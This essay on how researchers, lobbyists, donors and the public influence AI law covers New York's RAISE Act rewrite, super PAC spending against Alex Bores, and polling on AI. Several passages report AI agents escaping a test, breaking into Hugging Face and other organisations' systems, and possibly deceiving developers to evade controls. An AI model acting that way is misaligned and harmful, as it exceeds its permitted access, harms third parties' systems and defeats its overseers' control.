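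Testifying before Congress is harder to arrange. The majority party on a committee chooses most of the witnesses, and the minority usually chooses at least one. A witness submits a written statement, speaks for about five minutes and then takes questions. Committee staff often speak to possible witnesses beforehand, so a researcher who has already been useful to them has a better chance of being invited.

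Hearings can establish a fact that others then use, as California's August hearing did about the gap in SB 53's reporting rules, though they rarely change a member's mind on the spot. Briefings can lead to hearings. ControlAI says its work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament (Andrea Miotti, in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*). Most of the witnesses it lists came from organisations that want to stop the development of superintelligence, so members who wanted a range of views would have needed other witnesses too.

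### Fellowships and who pays for them

A fellowship puts an expert in a lawmaker's office for months. TechCongress, a non-profit that began placing fellows in 2016, recruits people with technical experience, who interview with congressional offices until both sides agree on a match. Fellows work much like other staff, drafting bills, preparing questions for hearings and meeting lobbyists. TechCongress pays them from donations, so the office gets their help free.

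The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, trains fellows and then places them in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks, also at donors' expense. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a similar program since 1973, and scientific societies pay for many of its fellows in Congress.

Some technical people come to Congress mid-career. Kiri Wagstaff, for example, worked on machine learning for space exploration at a NASA laboratory from 2003 to 2022 and later advised Congress on AI (Wagstaff 2025, *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*). Congress would struggle to hire many people like her on its ordinary salaries.

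In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working on AI in influential congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Critics said Open Philanthropy was in effect paying to draw Congress's attention away from present harms such as discrimination. They also said the licensing it favoured would help leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the funder.

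Horizon replied that it doesn't promote a policy agenda and that funders have no say in who becomes a fellow or where fellows are placed. The host office decides whether to take a fellow and supervises the work. This is a good answer to the charge that donors give fellows instructions, which nobody has shown they do. It is a less convincing answer to the concern that donors influence which subjects get experts. If a donor pays for fellows in AI safety and nobody pays for fellows in labour law, Congress will know more about AI safety. Fellows may also hope for a later job at an organisation with the same funder.

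Without fellows, though, most offices would rely more on lobbyists, whose employers have a much more direct interest in the result. Offices could at least tell the public who pays their fellows and keep those fellows away from decisions that affect the funder's grants or investments. It would be better for Congress to pay for technical staff itself, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

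### A small pool of experts

Experts on frontier AI are few enough that the same people move between government, AI companies, funders and research institutes. The November 2026 guidance on California's law by Singer and colleagues lists 13 writers and five advisers. According to its footnotes, six of these 18 people have since changed employers. Besides those who went to California's emergency office, Anthropic and OpenAI, two writers, Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, moved to Coefficient Giving, and a third moved to the Ada Lovelace Institute. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, the funder in the dispute over Horizon. Clare was also a leading writer of the International AI Safety Report.

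These moves can bring expertise into government, as Michael Chen's did in California. But a legislator who wants a second opinion may end up asking a former co-author of the first adviser. Advisers who might want a job at a laboratory or a grant from a funder also have a reason not to offend them, even if they never consciously act on it.

Long waiting periods between jobs would reduce this problem, but they would also keep people out of government when experts are already scarce. Disclosure has much smaller drawbacks. Singer and colleagues printed their contributors' job moves beside their names, and a committee could ask every witness to list recent employers, funders and any job offers.

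### What a useful briefing looks like

Lawmakers are most likely to use research that is timely, relevant, brief and well presented, according to *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023). For AI, this usually means a single page about an upcoming decision.

California's legislators, for example, can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. A researcher who wants SB 53 to cover losses of control that injure nobody could send the staff of the Assembly's privacy committee a page like this:

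> The decision is whether a developer should have to report a loss of control that injures nobody. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face, but the Office of Emergency Services says the attack did not meet the threshold for a report. California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Anthropic's models have also broken into other organisations' systems. The amendment would change the definition of a critical safety incident by adding "or unauthorised access to another person's computer system" after loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". We can't predict how many reports this would produce. If five developers each had 80 cases a year and all of them counted, the office would receive 400 reports a year, which would take about four full-time analysts at two days' work per report. The real number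 is probably lower, because many cases may never have reached anyone else's system. The main objection is that a report could reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it, but the law already keeps these reports confidential, and the amendment would not change that.

The page leaves out superintelligence, extinction and most of what the researcher knows. It begins with a real event because stories did at least as well as facts in the Schiffs' experiment, and because a legislator can retell it to a colleague. The proposed wording gives a busy staffer something to put in a bill. The staffing estimate of four analysts lets the committee check whether the office could handle the work, but also shows which assumptions an opponent would need to attack.

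The researcher should send the page before the staff start drafting, say who funds the work, and offer to answer questions by phone. If the staff reply that the real obstacle is money for the four analysts, the next page should cover the budget.

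## New York's RAISE Act and the money spent on AI policy

A researcher who gives policymakers a one-page briefing competes with companies that employ full-time lobbyists and whose executives can spend millions on an election. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul had the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act rewritten after the technology industry lobbied her, and a political group that OpenAI's president helps fund spent $8 million to keep Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, out of Congress.

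### Two versions of one law

The legislature passed RAISE in June 2025. Hochul signed that text in December, but only after lawmakers agreed to replace much of it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

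| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
| Scale of harm | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion |
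| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk of such harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Incidents to report | Include events that demonstrably raise the risk of such harm | Mostly events that have already hurt someone |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Dedicated office | None | One in the Department of Financial Services |

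The biggest loss was the ban on releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which the National Law Review lists among the original duties. It would have let the state act against a company before anyone got hurt. Hochul's concern about specificity was reasonable, because courts would have had to work out what "unreasonable" meant. But lawmakers could have defined the term instead of deleting the ban.

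The amendments also shortened the list of reportable incidents. Under the amended text published by the New York State Senate, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, as in California's SB 53. The Hugging Face breach would probably not count unless the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. Under the June version, OpenAI would at least have had to assess whether an attack by 700 agents showed an increased risk of critical harm.

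Developers with less than $500 million in revenue still have to report incidents and publish a short report on each new model. But the clause on the Attorney General's penalties mentions only large developers, so smaller ones face no fine if they fail to do so.

Other changes made the law stronger. The new office can write rules, while in California the Legislature must pass a new law to change a definition. A large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs before it develops or operates a frontier model in New York. If the company is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The law also kept the 72-hour deadline, though California allows 15 days.

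### Who asked for the changes

*New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying from the tech industry, but it doesn't connect any company to a particular change. *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, from Hochul's office, quotes Bores claiming to have defeated "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill", but he didn't name the oligarchs. Lobbyists in New York have to report their clients, their fees and the bills they worked on, but not the wording they asked for, so these filings can't show who wanted the release ban removed.

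The new text closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out. A company that operates in both states saves some legal work if both use the same definitions. This may explain the revenue threshold, the narrow list of incidents and even the $1 million penalty, which is also California's maximum.

But California's lawmakers had already cut that penalty from $10 million and dropped audits before SB 53 passed, and New York copied those concessions along with the rest of the law. A company that weakens the first state's law may therefore get a weaker law in the next state with much less effort.

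### Is the new office ready?

The office is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Hochul announced it in January 2026 without details of its structure or authority, according to the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). It got its first full-time employee in September, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported the state's statement that experts from the Department of Financial Services were already working on the law and that more full-time staff would arrive in the "coming weeks and months".

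The department will charge large developers for the whole cost of running the law, in proportional shares. The law doesn't set a budget, but an office of 20 people at $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year, or $1 million per company if five developers paid equal shares. This is a good arrangement because the companies can't refuse to pay and the office doesn't have to compete with schools and hospitals for money, though the department still has to decide how many people to hire.

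The RAISE Act's registration portal is open, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will enforce the state's AI laws and investigate possible harms (StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026)). A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The centre could supply technical skills that a small office of lawyers and financial regulators lacks. But the reporting duties only require developers to give documents to the state, so the centre would still need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

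The penalty for failing to register is weak. The office can charge $1,000 a day after a hearing, so a company that stayed unregistered for a year would owe $365,000. A spokesperson wouldn't tell reporters how the state would enforce registration.

DIGIT should be able to receive reports on 1 January, but there is less reason to think it will be able to judge them. An incident report could arrive that day. DIGIT has a little more time before the first summaries of internal risks, which companies file within 30 days of the end of each quarter. If the first quarter to count is the one that begins in January, those summaries are due by 30 April.

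### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a former computer engineer, sat in the State Assembly and was running for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. In November 2025 he became the first target of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation instead of state laws. It borrowed its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in 2024 to elect friendly candidates and defeat critics.

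The attack at first helped Bores, who wasn't close to being the front-runner, by making him the industry's first enemy, according to Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Leading the Future kept going, and its Democratic affiliate, Think Big, spent over $8 million against him, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. That is more than RAISE's maximum penalties for a company's first three violations, which total $7 million.

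Public First, a group that supports stricter regulation and gets much of its money from Anthropic, spent $15 million to help him. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* gives a lower total of roughly $20 million for all AI groups, and reports that only one House primary on record has cost more than this one.

Bores lost on 23 June by about four percentage points to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly (City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026)). It's hard to credit the result to Leading the Future, because the AI money on Bores's side was almost twice as much. Lasher was also Nadler's chosen successor and had worked for Hochul, so he might well have won without any advertisements about Bores.

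Whether or not the ads worked, the campaign could still discourage other legislators from sponsoring AI bills, because they would know that a sponsor in New York faced $8 million of them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, says the campaign was meant to intimidate in this way. But those legislators would also have seen a rival group spend $15 million on the sponsor's behalf.

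Leading the Future also lost some support because of the attack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of a planned $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which carries a Bloomberg report. Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder the group had named, said he would not donate again.

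### Who paid for the midterms

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections, and Public First says it spent more than $63 million. Both totals are well below the $166 million that Fairshake spent and the more than $445 million that Elon Musk put in.

Totals for money raised are less reliable. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future said its network had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. Announcing a large total would help the network if it wants to worry politicians.

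Most of the network's known money came from a few people. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and Brockman and his wife gave $25 million. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, put the donors' total political spending, mainly for Republicans, at $116 million for Andreessen and Horowitz and $50 million for the Brockmans.

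Unlike Brockman, who gave as an individual, Anthropic donates as a company. In February it pledged $20 million to Public First, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Scripps News later found that Anthropic had given half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of the same network. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races through its own super PACs.

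Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's, but many of them were running in safe seats. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won (85%), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time of that count. If 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its help, about 38 of them would have won anyway.

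Most of the riskier candidates it backed lost. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, and over $500,000 each on two losing House candidates in Montana and North Carolina. Both networks spent mainly on primaries. According to HR NEWS's summary of an analysis by *The Intercept*, only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races.

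Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Public First had more dependable allies. It helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, and supported Celeste Maloy, the Republican behind the SAFE draft. Wiener held his views long before Public First existed, so the group didn't need to change his mind.

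Opponents of regulation also need fewer senators on their side than supporters do, because 41 can block a bill. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded advocates of the 60-vote threshold.

### What donors get from a congressional office

Political scientists have long struggled to measure what donations buy, because people tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman got around this with an experiment published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2016. A campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and described them to the other offices only as constituents.

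Of the offices that knew about the donations, 18.8% offered a meeting with the member of Congress or a senior aide, compared with 5.5% of the others. For meetings with the member or the chief of staff, the figures were 12.5% and 2.4%. The difference is large, but few offices in either group offered such meetings, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

The experiment measured access, not whether a meeting changed anyone's vote. It also involved ordinary donors and didn't vary how much they had given, so it can't show the effect of $12.5 million. Still, if 100 donors from AI companies and 100 researchers who had never donated each asked a different office for a meeting, about 19 of the donors and five or six of the researchers would see someone senior, at the rates in the experiment.

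### Technical knowledge or capture?

A respectable defence of lobbying is that lawmakers need to know things that only the companies know. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying works mostly as a subsidy, in which lobbyists give research, drafting and advice to legislators who already share their aims but lack the staff to pursue them. This help can be useful in AI policy. For example, when OpenAI suggested in August how to strengthen SB 53, it knew more about agents that escape than any legislator did.

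The economist George Stigler gave the opposing account in 1971, arguing that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule can be worth a lot of money to a few companies while costing each member of the public very little, so the companies work much harder to influence it. Frontier AI fits this description well, since a handful of companies have billions of dollars at stake.

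Stigler's argument applies to Anthropic's money as much as to Brockman's. A company can sincerely favour regulation and still prefer the rules it already follows. According to RAISE, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Requiring this good practice by law is sensible because a company can't then drop it when competition gets harder, but it is also the kind of law that a large developer would find easiest to accept.

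A lobbyist hired only for expertise should earn as much after a friendly senator retires as before. But Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. In 2014, Marianne Bertrand and two colleagues found that lobbyists often changed subjects when the politicians they knew moved to other committees, which an expert in one subject would have little reason to do. So clients seem to pay for access as well as expertise. Neither study was about AI, where a company's own safety engineers may have more to teach a legislator than a hired lobbyist does.

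Lawmakers can judge a company's objection to a single law by asking whether a more precise rule would have met it. In RAISE, using California's revenue threshold made it clearer who had to comply. Deleting the release ban also removed a vague phrase, but it removed the protection too, and nothing about the technology required that loss. Lawmakers can also check whether experts with no money at stake give the same advice, and whether a company's warnings come true. For example, if a developer says it can't report an incident within 72 hours, its reports in 2027 will show whether it did.

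DIGIT's rulemaking could leave a much better record than the 2025 negotiations did. The office will normally have to answer public comments, and it could also publish what companies ask for in private. Suppose a developer wants "extensive" internal use to mean use by more than 1,000 employees, arguing that a lower threshold would create too much paperwork. The office could ask the Binghamton centre whether that definition would miss a team of ten people running thousands of agents. If it would, and DIGIT adopted the definition anyway, the public could see which company had asked for it.

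## Public opinion, open letters and public consultation

Most people can vote, answer a pollster, sign an open letter, comment on a proposed rule, join a citizens' assembly or write to their representative, even if they can't put $8 million into a congressional race or spend months working in a lawmaker's office. Politicians can learn what worries people from polls and elections, but get little help from them with the details of a law. Comments on a draft rule can change its wording, though far fewer people write them.

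### How the answer changes with the question

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adults conducted between 16 June and 19 July. In it, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 58% said too little.

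That question didn't include any downside of regulating. On 9 and 10 March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters to choose the bigger risk: letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, or imposing strict rules that might allow countries like China to become the world leader. Limited regulation was chosen by 43% and strict rules by 33%, while 23% weren't sure. The two surveys differ in other ways too, but the mention of China probably explains much of the gap between their results.

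Two September polls on pausing AI development show a similar difference. In one, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill, which includes a pause and a ban on superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

A few days later, from 13 to 15 September, Public First, a London research firm that shares its name with a political group Anthropic funds, polled 2,064 US adults for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that only 48% wanted to pause AI development, while 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. Among people who chose a side, support for a pause was 73% in the first poll and 61% in the second. The remaining gap may come from the different samples, or from the bill's promise that the pause would end once there were rules.

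People can also want things that are hard to combine. In a poll of 2,051 adults taken from 16 to 18 September, most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but the most common preference was to slow AI down, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Very few wanted to stop it completely. A senator could quote this poll to argue for or against the SAFE draft.

Polls are even less help on questions such as preemption. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15% said the states should, and 33% weren't sure. Companies that want a single national law can fairly cite this result, but Annenberg didn't ask whether a federal law should cancel stricter state laws, which is what Congress is arguing about.

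### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. Some measures limited the size of the buildings, some required a public hearing before approval, and others were outright bans, as Javaid (2026) explains in *From data centers to abortion*. Voters sided against the industry in all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra review of industrial projects, according to the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. (Early counts were lower because some places hadn't finished counting.)

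The Ohio towns of Conneaut and Defiance banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and Granville and Piqua banned all data centres (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026).

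A site that could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would draw about 45 megawatts, by the earlier estimate, so it couldn't be built in Conneaut, but the developer could build it in another town or state. None of the measures regulates how a company must test a model or whether it may release one.

### Electricity bills, jobs and AGI

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. They add that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy worried voters more.

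The 56% is weak evidence of public concern about AGI, because the question combined AI with data centres. People angry about their electricity bills would have given the same answer as people afraid of superintelligence.

In August, researchers asked 1,000 Americans to describe their views on data centres in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of the answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry.

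Between Annenberg's early spring and July surveys, people became more opposed to local data centres but not noticeably more worried about AI itself. Opposition to a local data centre rose from 49% to 61%. The share who thought the government had done too little about AI went from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, but both changes are small enough to be chance.

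The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an October poll of 2,545 adults, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction. The Politico poll's headline figure was that 63% of Americans think AI could destroy humanity, but that includes 26% who called the risk only moderate. The other 37% called it significant or almost certain, which is close to the 33% in the October poll.

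Voters who think AI does more harm than good are also more likely to oppose a local data centre, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Politicians who won votes on one issue may also act on the other. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning against local data centres, wants to pause AI development. Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, according to Crowell & Moring.

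So far Congress has moved faster on electricity than on frontier AI, and neither chamber has passed a frontier AI bill. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy bill that would, among other things, protect households from costs that data centres add to their electricity bills. Senators had introduced it in September, before the election, though some may have voted for it because of the election.

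### Two open letters and a resignation

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people later signed the statement.

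The Future of Life Institute (2025) also published a poll that month, in which just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. It's reasonable for a campaign to pay for a poll, but the wording then deserves a close look.

The White House took none of the action the statement called for. Two months after the statement, it issued an order against state AI laws. British peers debated a moratorium in January 2026, and in September Sanders and Casar in Washington and Alex Sobel in London proposed bans. These proposals resemble the statement, but something else may have prompted them. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and ControlAI had been briefing British politicians for well over a year.

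In the second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", CBS News reported. Asking for tools is a smaller request than asking for a pause, and is probably easier to sign for people who want to keep working at an AI company.

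In September the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI, but nothing they have announced would slow development. The closest match to the letter in American legislation is the December SAFE draft, which would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. Its sponsors may have been responding to the letter or to the summer's hacking incidents.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, saying that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several researchers backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's safety research, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, though he called the risk from current models low. A company's own staff rarely give such warnings while the company is selling the product.

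A lot happened in the next three weeks:

- On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay in favour of slowing down. The Blaze says the employees' warnings prompted it.
- On 15 September Sanders and Bannon spoke at the same forum in Washington in favour of a stronger response to AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen called that day for mandatory safeguards and a full testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.
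- On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to recommend stronger laws.
- On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House accord.

Sanders and Casar announced their plan the week before Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't have prompted it. Newsom and Trump were also dealing with a series of hacking incidents. The resignation may have affected the timing of their decisions, but nobody has shown that any of them depended on it.

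Open letters can also be useful long after the news coverage ends. In 2025 García Martínez was still using the 2023 statement on extinction to persuade British parliamentarians.

### Ten thousand comments on a plan

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what to put in a national AI Action Plan. It received 10,068 comments by the March deadline and published them in April. Companies, universities, trade associations, advocacy groups and local governments wrote in, but most comments came from individuals. Many were artists and writers who didn't want companies to train AI on their work without permission.

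The plan came out that July. It doesn't credit its recommendations to particular comments, so outsiders can only infer the comments' influence by comparing the texts. OpenAI had asked for relief from state AI laws, and the plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. Anthropic had asked the government to keep testing models for national security risks, and the plan gave that job to CAISI.

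The plan doesn't mention copyright, so the artists got nothing from it. On the day it came out, Trump said that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book their models learn from. Dozens of advocacy groups complained that the industry had in effect written the plan, and published a "People's AI Action Plan" in reply.

A match between a comment and the plan doesn't prove influence. The administration already disliked state regulation, and the companies could also make their case in private. But research on ordinary federal rules suggests a similar bias. In a 2006 study in the *Journal of Politics*, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments. Agencies tended to move their rules toward what businesses wanted, but not toward what other commenters wanted.

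### How officials read a comment

People who commented on the Action Plan had little legal leverage, because the White House had only asked for information and didn't have to respond. But an agency that proposes a binding rule normally publishes a draft, accepts comments for a month or two, and must respond to the significant ones when it issues the final rule. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection.

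Agency staff usually begin by grouping identical letters and sorting the rest by the part of the rule they discuss. Specialists then read the comments on their part of the rule, decide whether any justify a change, and draft the agency's answer. A thousand copies of the same letter may therefore count as one argument. Officials also have good reason to distrust large numbers of comments. The US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake.

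A usable comment identifies a particular clause, explains what is wrong with it and offers better wording. For example, New York's DIGIT might propose that a developer must publish a new report whenever it retrains a model. A commenter could point out that a company can make a model much more capable without retraining it, by connecting it to new software tools. They could then suggest adding "or gives the model access to tools that materially increase its capabilities", and estimate how many more reports this would produce. A general comment that AI is dangerous and needs strict rules would give the staff nothing to change. People who aren't experts can write usable comments if they have read the draft.

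### Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements

A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, chosen to resemble the population, to learn about a subject and recommend what to do. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry held an online assembly on AI and false information, including scam advertisements that used faked videos of famous people.

The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. It selected about 450 of the people who volunteered, so that the group matched the population in characteristics such as age and region. They met by video in groups of about ten and discussed what online platforms should have to do about the scams. Among other things, participants wanted platforms to verify who was paying for an advertisement and to share liability for victims' losses if they failed to act. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, says more than 85%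 agreed on the main proposals.

In July 2024 Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law with similar duties. Proposals from citizens' assemblies are rarely adopted this quickly, but the ministry was already looking for ways to stop the scams and may have proposed much the same law anyway. About one in 440 of the people who got a text message took part, and people willing to give up a day to discuss online fraud may not think like everyone else.

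Taiwan's ministry asked about a harm people had already seen, and it could act on the answer. An assembly on AGI would have to cover systems that don't exist yet, so participants would depend on experts chosen by the organisers, which would give the organisers more influence. It could still usefully consider questions of values on which technical experts have no special authority, such as how much risk of catastrophe would be acceptable in return for faster medical progress.

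A cheaper option is a survey that explains the subject first. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents about AI's benefits and the worries about it, including that someone could use it to shut down an energy grid or take control of weapons. But respondents in such a survey can't question an expert or hear from each other.

### Writing to a legislator

The political scientist Daniel Bergan tested whether emails from the public change how legislators vote. In 2006, health groups in New Hampshire were campaigning for a bill to make workplaces smoke-free. Bergan randomly chose which members of the state's House of Representatives the groups' supporters would email. On the decisive vote, the emails raised the chance that a member supported the bill by roughly 20 percentage points, though the study was too small to measure the effect precisely.

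In a later experiment in Michigan, Bergan and Richard Cole found that phone calls from constituents raised legislators' support for a bill against school bullying by about 12 percentage points. Both effects are large for such an inexpensive way to lobby.

Neither experiment is strong evidence about a vote in Congress on frontier AI. New Hampshire's House has 400 members, each of whom represented about 3,300 people at the time, and most have no staff of their own. A US House member represents about 760,000 people. If 20 emails are enough to get a New Hampshire member's attention, the same share of a US House member's constituents would have to send about 4,600. The New Hampshire bills were also easy to understand, and nobody was spending tens of millions of dollars on elections because of them.

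Contacting a state legislator is therefore probably a better use of time, especially since many of the important AI laws so far have come from the states. A message is also more likely to help if it names a bill and arrives before the vote.

### Does public pressure make bad law?

Public pressure can easily produce badly drafted law, because voters react to the latest scandal and few of them read a bill's definitions. In the Data for Progress poll, 68% supported the Sanders–Casar bill after hearing what it was meant to do, although its definition of superintelligence might cover products already on sale. That support gives legislators a reason to pass the bill quickly, but not to fix the definition.

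Supporters of public involvement reply that the public can decide which problems matter while experts draft the rules. America's drug law of 1962 is an example. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mostly over its prices, and by June 1962 his colleagues had gutted his bill. In July the press reported how close thalidomide had come to the American market. Public alarm revived the bill, and it became law in October. The law's requirement for "adequate and well-controlled" studies drew on the advice of pharmacologists, but Congress would probably not have passed it that year without the public alarm.

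This works only if a good draft already exists when the public gets alarmed. It also lets politicians choose which concern to answer. Kefauver had started with proposals on prices, but they didn't survive. In November 2026 voters gave their clearest instructions on data centres, and a member of Congress could satisfy many of them with a law on electricity bills that doesn't change frontier developers' safety practices.
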